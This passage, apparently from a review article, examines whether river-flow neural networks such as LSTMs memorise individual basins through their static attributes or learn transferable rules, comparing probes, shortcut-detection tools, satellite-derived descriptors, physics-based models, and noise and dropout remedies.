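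*When Certificates Fail* (2026) reports using a linear probe on a network that had learned a task from brain recordings of 15 people. The probe identified the right person 48% of the time in recording sessions it had not trained on, compared with about 7% for guessing. In a control with the people's names shuffled, its accuracy fell to chance, so the result was not an artefact of the method.

A successful probe shows that the network has the information but not that the network uses it. In a river LSTM, the attributes enter the network every day, so a probe will probably identify the basin whatever the network has learned. Probing is more informative for a network that receives only weather data.

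Researchers can also erase the part of the internal state that identifies the unit and check whether predictions get worse. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* includes this among its five diagnostic checks. In one network it studied, a nonlinear classifier could still identify the person after a linear method was used to erase their identity. So if predictions don't change after erasure, the identity may still be there.

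Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly a network stored an attribute and looked at what else changed. They tested whether a network trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays used the patient's age as a shortcut.

They gave the network a second output that predicted age. During training, errors in this output could push the shared layers to store more information about age or, with the sign reversed, to discard it. They trained five networks with each of 25 settings. They then measured how well each network's internal features predicted age, how accurately it detected effusion and how much its error rates varied with age, which they call unfairness. They count the use of age as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy.

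| Training data | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased, with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced, with the age difference removed | +0.12 | 0.22 |

A negative correlation means networks with less information about age tended to be fairer. The correlation was strongest in the biased data, where age was most useful for guessing the diagnosis, and disappeared in the balanced data.

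The amount of information a network stored about age was a poor guide to how much that information affected fairness. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose features could predict age to within about nine years on average. Error rates differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data. In a separate test on skin conditions, acne was strongly related to age and the network stored a lot of information about age, but varying the amount had no significant effect on fairness.

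For rivers, the second output could predict the basin's identity, and the score on unseen basins could replace fairness as the measure. If that score rose as the network stored less about identity, recognising basins had probably been making its predictions there worse. A fall would be harder to interpret, because climate and slope both distinguish basins and help to predict their flow. Forcing the network to discard information about identity may therefore also remove useful evidence.

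### Can software detect shortcuts automatically?

Several recent tools search for shortcuts in a network's internal features or its responses to inputs. They can suggest where to look, but their reliability varies. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 20 detection methods and tested 12 of them on artificial data with shortcuts of known strength. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none, and four never reported one because the data lacked the information about training or predictions that they need.

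Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to flag a shortcut removed all the false alarms, but this rule would also have missed the weakest shortcuts, which only five methods flagged.

*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports a method that found 79% of shortcuts in its tests and had no false positives on datasets without them. The method detects patterns that reveal a class, such as a diagnosis, so it would need adapting for a continuous quantity like river flow.

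*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) tries to predict failure under new conditions from the shape of a network's internal representations. It links low values of some dimension measures to reliance on a small set of features, as one would expect from a model that recognises cows by the grass around them. A river model that memorised separate responses for hundreds of basins might not show these low values, because it would need many features to tell the basins apart. Researchers would first have to test the method on river models known to use attributes as identifiers, such as those trained with random numbers as attributes.

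### What each result means

The table lists the main patterns and the conclusion each one supports.

| Result | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| Every unit has unique attributes | The network could use them as identifiers |
| Real attributes and random numbers give the same seen gain | A label is enough on seen units, but the network may have learned more |
| The seen gain is large and the transfer gain is zero or negative | The attributes work mainly as identifiers in practice, perhaps because they are poor or the units are few |
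| Both gains are positive, but the transfer gain is smaller | Some of what the network learned carries over, and the difference alone doesn't show how much it memorised |
| The transfer gain disappears when whole regions are held out | The network was relying on similar neighbours, or can't extrapolate |
| Shuffling all attributes in a finished network greatly increases the error | The network relies on them, either as evidence or as labels |
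| A probe can identify the unit from the network's internal state | The network stores the information but may not use it |
| Suppressing identity improves predictions for unseen units | Recognising units was probably doing harm |

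## What makes a model learn from attributes instead of memorising units?

A model that will only forecast units in its training data can legitimately use attributes as identifiers to retrieve what it learned from each unit's record. Traffic forecasters add identity codes for this purpose, and random values or learned embeddings can serve as identifiers for rivers with gauges.

In 2025, Heudorfer and colleagues still advised practitioners to keep all the attributes. Real attributes usually identify a basin the model was trained on about as well as random numbers do, so keeping them does little harm. They also allow the model to be used if someone later needs a forecast at a new site. An agency with poor maps and a fixed set of gauges might do better with an identifying code for each basin, at least until its basins change.

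A model meant for new units must use attributes as more than labels. Researchers mostly judge remedies for memorisation by the score on unseen basins, which is the right measure for forecasting. But a higher score doesn't show that a network has stopped using attributes as identifiers.

In the earlier example with cracked rock, even a network that had learned the sand rule was off by 5 days on new basins and stored a 5-day correction for each training basin. Suppose a better map lets it predict 2 of those 5 days. Its error on new basins falls to 3 days, but it still has to identify each training basin to apply the remaining 3-day correction.

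### Better attributes

In 2026, Heudorfer and colleagues compared the benefits of better data and better network design, holding out a fifth of the 531 CAMELS-US basins at a time. They reasoned that a capable network can extract what it needs from data close to the original measurements, whereas processed attributes such as leaf area discard information. They therefore replaced the vegetation attributes with satellite data, and described terrain and weather by several percentiles instead of one average. They left out soil and geology attributes because the maps behind them rely largely on expert judgement.

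Some of the satellite data came from MODIS, an instrument that measures reflected light in seven bands. The rest came from AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that compresses satellite images and other data into 64 numbers for each small patch of land. The table gives the results for a standard LSTM.

| Static inputs | Values per basin | Median NSE on unseen basins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.634 |
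| CAMELS attributes | 27 | 0.696 |
| MODIS | 49 | 0.668 |
| MODIS, terrain, weather and coordinates | 96 | 0.694 |
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 0.705 |
| AlphaEarth and terrain | 75 | 0.717 |
| AlphaEarth, terrain, weather and coordinates | 111 | 0.718 |

AlphaEarth alone beat the CAMELS attributes by 0.009, and adding terrain raised the lead to 0.021. Weather summaries and coordinates then added almost nothing, although each helps on its own. The AlphaEarth numbers probably already encode much about climate and location, so part of their benefit may come from helping the model match a new basin to similar ones nearby.

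The evidence for these gains is fairly weak. Heudorfer and colleagues compared the score distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The p-value was 0.364 for AlphaEarth alone against the CAMELS attributes, and 0.061 for the full AlphaEarth set. The second result is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level they had set. They also describe the full AlphaEarth set as not significantly better than the full MODIS set at 95% confidence, but they report a p-value of 0.018, which would be significant.

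All the scores are for unseen basins, so they don't show whether the network relied less on identifying the basins it was trained on. The larger sets could even make identification easier, because 111 numbers distinguish basins at least as well as 27.

*Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* compared AlphaEarth with 17 CAMELS attributes, using all 671 basins. The two did almost equally well on familiar basins, but AlphaEarth did better on unseen ones, with an NSE of 0.612 against 0.553, according to Heudorfer and colleagues. Inputs that work equally well as labels for familiar basins can therefore differ in how much they help a model predict new ones.

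The gap of 0.059 probably overstates AlphaEarth's advantage. Both scores are below the 0.634 that Heudorfer and colleagues obtained without attributes, though they used more weather data. The advantage also disappeared when training excluded an entire group of similar basins. This suggests that AlphaEarth helps a network more with finding similar basins than with learning a rule that holds everywhere.

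Better geological maps can also help, as they did for the LSTM in the Moselle and Garonne river systems. In earlier work on the Moselle, do Nascimento and colleagues found that a more detailed map moved geology from one of the attribute groups least correlated with flow behaviour to the one most correlated. Leaving out geology may therefore make sense with the maps behind CAMELS-US, but not where better ones exist.

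### Changing how the network takes in attributes

Heudorfer and colleagues also tried two changes to the network. The first was an embedding layer, which turns the attributes into 50 new numbers before they reach the LSTM. The second was cross-attention, which weights the information from the attributes according to the day's weather, so their effect can vary from day to day.

| Static inputs | Standard LSTM | Embedding layer | Cross-attention |
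|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS attributes | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.703 |
| MODIS, terrain, weather and coordinates | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.715 |
| AlphaEarth, terrain, weather and coordinates | 0.718 | 0.721 | 0.714 |

The best combination was the full AlphaEarth set with an embedding layer. Its median NSE is 0.726 in the paper's abstract but 0.721 in the results table and conclusion. It beats the standard network with CAMELS attributes by 0.025, or about 8% of the remaining error (p = 0.072). This lead is probably somewhat too high, because the combination is the best of many scored on the same basins.

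Neither change prevents the model from using attributes to look up individual basins. Fifty numbers are more than enough to tell 531 basins apart, and cross-attention still receives each basin's unique set of attributes. The gains more likely come from making the information easier to use. Cross-attention helped most with the full MODIS set and not at all with the full AlphaEarth set.

Heudorfer and colleagues looked inside the networks with a measure called effective rank. They recorded the numbers stored in the LSTM's 256 cells on every test day, which gives a table of days by cells for each basin. A standard calculation splits this table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each one. If p_i is pattern i's share of the total strength, then

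effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Three equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 3. If their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 1.9, because one pattern dominates. Its maximum here is 256.

In networks with an embedding layer, the effective rank of the numbers stored in the cells was 108 with CAMELS attributes and 114 with either full satellite set. But the effective rank of the cells' outputs was 133 with CAMELS, 128 with MODIS and 125 with AlphaEarth. Heudorfer and colleagues take this to mean that the better networks do more of their processing in memory, and conclude that these networks represent hydrology better.

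Effective rank is not enough to support that conclusion. It counts the patterns a network uses for a basin, and a general rule and a stored response could produce the same count. The paper also contradicts itself about the network without attributes, placing it at the bottom of the range and then above all the others. Measuring a network trained on random numbers would show whether effective rank can distinguish evidence from labels.

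*From hydrological laws to catchment models* found no clear advantage on unseen basins for the 2019 "entity-aware" LSTM, which lets attributes affect only the input gate. It scored 0.722 in the United States, against 0.719 for a standard LSTM, and slightly lower than the standard LSTM in Britain and Australia. The input gate alone still gives each basin 256 settings, which is plenty for the model to be able to memorise individual basins.

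*A HydroLSTM-Based Machine-Learning Approach to Discovering Regionalized Representations of Catchment Dynamics* (De la Fuente, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) separates the two tasks that an ordinary network learns together. A small recurrent network with a single memory cell learns how a basin turns weather into flow, and a random forest uses the attributes to assign each basin to a class of basins that behave alike. The researchers alternate between the two steps because different weights in the small network can produce nearly the same behaviour.

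This design, called Regional HydroLSTM, limits memorisation of individual basins as long as there are far fewer classes than basins. The forest could still identify a basin from its exact attributes, but it could only assign that basin a response shared by its class. A basin that behaves unlike any class will therefore get a poor prediction. De la Fuente and colleagues designed the model mainly to make regional models easier to interpret.

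### Learning descriptors from maps

Basin2Vec, by Talha and colleagues, changes the descriptors themselves by learning 64 numbers per basin from gridded maps of 9,067 US basins. Training pulls together descriptions of the same basin in different years, and descriptions of overlapping basins. It pushes the descriptions of other basins apart, but less strongly if the basins are similar in size and shape.

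This procedure partly trains the descriptors to identify basins, since it rewards them for staying the same within a basin and differing between basins. It pushes the descriptors of similar basins apart less strongly, which counteracts this effect. Talha and colleagues cite the high effective rank of their descriptors as a sign of diversity. But random numbers would also have a very high effective rank, so it doesn't show that the descriptors contain useful evidence.

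Basin2Vec's reported 3.5-fold improvement on unseen basins is a ratio of median NSEs, averaged over five kinds of network. The table gives the scores for the LSTM.

| Descriptor | Familiar basins | Unseen basins |
|---|---|---|
| Basin2Vec | 0.782 | 0.460 |
| CAMELS attributes | 0.747 | 0.071 |
| SatCLIP, a general description of location | 0.719 | 0.132 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.641 | 0.079 |

Basin2Vec clearly beat the alternatives in this experiment, but they did surprisingly badly. Other LSTMs with CAMELS attributes have scored about 0.69, and Basin2Vec's 0.460 is below even the 0.634 that Heudorfer and colleagues obtained without attributes. The ratio therefore reflects the weak baselines more than how well Basin2Vec would do in a stronger set-up.

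The drop from 0.747 to 0.071 is what we would expect if the network used attributes as arbitrary labels, but training choices could also have caused it. Talha and colleagues decided when to stop training by testing on later years from the training basins, which may favour a network that has memorised those basins. A version trained the same way on weather inputs alone would show whether the attributes were doing harm.

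Removing the direct input of basin size and shape cut Basin2Vec's score on unseen basins from 0.460 to 0.064. Most of its advantage may come from these few simple measurements, although the CAMELS attributes include basin area and still scored only 0.071. Giving size and shape to all the networks would help to settle this.

### Letting attributes set the parameters of a physical model

Attributes can also set the parameters of a traditional river model, such as how fast its groundwater store drains. Whether this prevents memorisation depends on how freely the parameters can vary between basins.

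do Nascimento and colleagues tested a strict version alongside their LSTM. They divided each basin into areas of low, medium and high permeability. All areas of one class in a river system share the same parameters, and a basin's flow is the average over its areas, weighted by size. The model has only 15 adjustable numbers for the whole river system. The scores use the square root of flow, and the last column gives the correlation between observed and predicted shares of slow flow on new basins.

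| Geological input | NSE on tuning basins | NSE on new basins and years | Correlation for slow flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Global map | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| European map | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Regional map | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Random geology did not improve the model even on the basins used to tune it. This is much more direct evidence against lookup than a high score on new basins. With random labels, the model can only mix three shared responses in arbitrary proportions, so it cannot store a separate response for each basin. By contrast, do Nascimento and colleagues left out the LSTM's training scores because they expected them to be high whatever the geological input.

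The strict traditional model was less accurate, though, scoring 0.76 with the regional map on new basins and years, compared with 0.82 for the LSTM. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers tuned the traditional model on only 11 to 16 basins at a time and trained the LSTM on about 78.

The strict model also depends more on the map being right. In the north-western Moselle, where the global map wrongly shows high permeability, the strict model did worse with that map than with no geological data. The LSTM's scores there fell much less, perhaps because it had 17 other attributes.

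Using a neural network to set the model's parameters makes the model more flexible, but it also lets the model memorise basins again. Degenne and colleagues showed this with an annual water-balance model, in which random descriptors worked nearly as well as real ones on basins it had trained on. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* also cites earlier work in which models with such networks fit the data almost as well with deliberately damaged physical equations as with intact ones. The equations therefore don't always constrain what the network learns.

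That paper introduces CaRT+, a model with 11 water stores and 35 parameters per basin. A neural network calculates the parameters from the basin's attributes. To memorise the 593 familiar US basins, the network would need to store about 21,000 numbers, which is not many for a network of this kind.

The next table compares the median NSE of CaRT+ and four other models. In HBV, a traditional model, a network also sets fixed parameters for each basin. Differentiable HBV runs 16 copies of HBV together, and an LSTM sets their parameters, some of which change daily.

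| Model | Britain, seen | Britain, unseen | US, seen | US, unseen | Australia, seen | Australia, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRT+ | 0.863 | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.674 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.735 | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| Differentiable HBV | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.713 | 0.677 | 0.748 | 0.677 |
| Standard LSTM | 0.869 | 0.723 | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.762 | 0.692 |
| "Entity-aware" LSTM | 0.862 | 0.714 | 0.754 | 0.722 | 0.753 | 0.681 |

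CaRT+ matched the LSTMs on familiar basins but had no general advantage on new ones. It had the highest median on unseen basins in Britain, but in a basin-by-basin comparison its typical difference from the standard LSTM was −0.002, which could easily have been zero. In Australia, CaRT+ scored 0.037 lower than the standard LSTM in the typical unseen basin. Each unseen group has only 56 to 68 basins, and the seen and unseen groups cover different rivers, so the drops between them only roughly indicate how much performance falls on new basins.

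CaRT+ failed badly on nine unseen US basins, where its NSE was negative. In the typical one, only about 10% of the rain reached the river, compared with 37% in the other unseen basins. The attributes contained no information about where the rest of the water went. Because CaRT+ has to conserve water, it simulated the surplus as river flow. Stopping the model from using attributes to look up memorised basins wouldn't fix this error, because the missing information would still be missing.

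Physical equations may help more when a model has no nearby basins to learn from. *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions* (2023) tested models in which a network sets the parameters of water-balance equations. When the researchers held out random basins, these models came close to an LSTM or beat it, depending on the weather data. When the researchers held out whole regions, these models beat the LSTM.

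The paper attributes this to the parameters, whose geographical patterns remained stable even when the training data were very sparse. That is consistent with the network having learned a general relation between attributes and parameters. But the equations may also keep predictions reasonable when the parameters are poor. Repeating the test with random numbers in place of attributes would show how much these models rely on using attributes to identify basins.

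### Training on more basins

Training on more basins gives the network more examples to learn a general rule from and fewer weights per basin for memorising. An LSTM with about 550 weights per basin when trained on 531 basins would have only about 30 per basin when trained on 10,000. More basins should therefore favour a general rule, unless researchers also enlarge the network.

*Utilizing Earth Foundation Models to Enhance the Simulation Performance of Hydrological Models* tested predictions for 100 unseen basins, using training sets of different sizes chosen either at random or by similarity to the target. With AlphaEarth inputs, similar basins worked better than random ones when the training set was small, but this advantage shrank as the set grew. Adding more basins did not consistently improve predictions.

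One explanation is that similar basins are the most useful, and a larger set adds mostly dissimilar ones. That would fit a network that relies on similar basins more than it learns a general rule.

### Noise, dropout and early stopping

Adding random noise to the attributes during training should make an exact lookup harder. If the noise in each rescaled attribute has a small standard deviation σ, the average squared error for a basin is roughly

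squared error without noise + σ² × (sum of squared slopes)

The slope for an attribute is how much the prediction changes per unit of that attribute. Suppose two basins differ by only 0.1 in one attribute, but their drainage times differ by 10 days. A network that fits both needs a slope of about 100 days per unit, so noise of 0.1 in the attribute adds about 100 to its squared error. A rule under which drainage time changes by 10 days over 2 units has a slope of 5, and the same noise adds only 0.25. Training with noise therefore favours the rule with the smaller slope.

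The amount of noise matters. CaRT+ adds noise of 0.1 to each attribute during training. This moves a basin by only about 0.5, while two basins are typically about 7 apart, so a lookup could probably still distinguish most of them.

*From hydrological laws to catchment models* measured the effect of adding noise when the trained model makes predictions. It ran CaRT+ 32 times for each basin, with different noise in the attributes each time, and averaged the predicted flows.

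| Noise at prediction | US, seen | US, unseen | Australia, seen | Australia, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 0.674 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| 0.3 | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.672 |
| 0.5 | 0.748 | 0.704 | 0.760 | 0.708 |

With noise of 0.5, scores rose on unseen basins and fell on seen ones, as one would expect if the noise blurred details the network had stored about individual basins. In Britain, however, the same noise lowered the score on seen basins from 0.863 to 0.830 and raised it on unseen ones by only 0.01.

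The paper offers another explanation. When attributes are poor predictors of how a basin behaves, relying on one set of parameters is overconfident, and averaging several predictions reduces the squared error. This fits the US results, where dry basins gained most. Averaging also helped slightly on familiar basins in the US and Australia at a noise level of 0.3, so reduced memorisation can't explain the whole effect. The best noise level differs between countries, so anyone using the method would need to choose it using basins held out within the training set.

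Dropout is another common way to discourage memorisation. At each training step it switches off a random part of the network. Heudorfer et al. and do Nascimento et al. both apply 40% dropout to the LSTM's outputs. But the attributes have already shifted the LSTM's gate values by then, so this kind of dropout doesn't stop the network from identifying the basin.

Researchers could instead hide all the attributes in some training examples. This would teach the network a general response for when it doesn't know the basin, which forecasters could then use for a river unlike any in the training data. Hiding only a few attributes at a time would do little, since the rest usually still identify the basin. Hiding them all might have helped with the groundwater wells, where unfamiliar attributes did slight harm. The idea is plausible but appears to be untested on rivers.

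A simpler option is to stop training when predictions on held-out basins are at their best. Do Nascimento and colleagues set aside a fifth of their basins for this. If a network learns general rules before it learns individual basins, stopping then should limit memorisation, though it leaves fewer basins to train on. Comparing the results with those from stopping the same runs by their scores on basins used in training would show how much the stopping rule matters.
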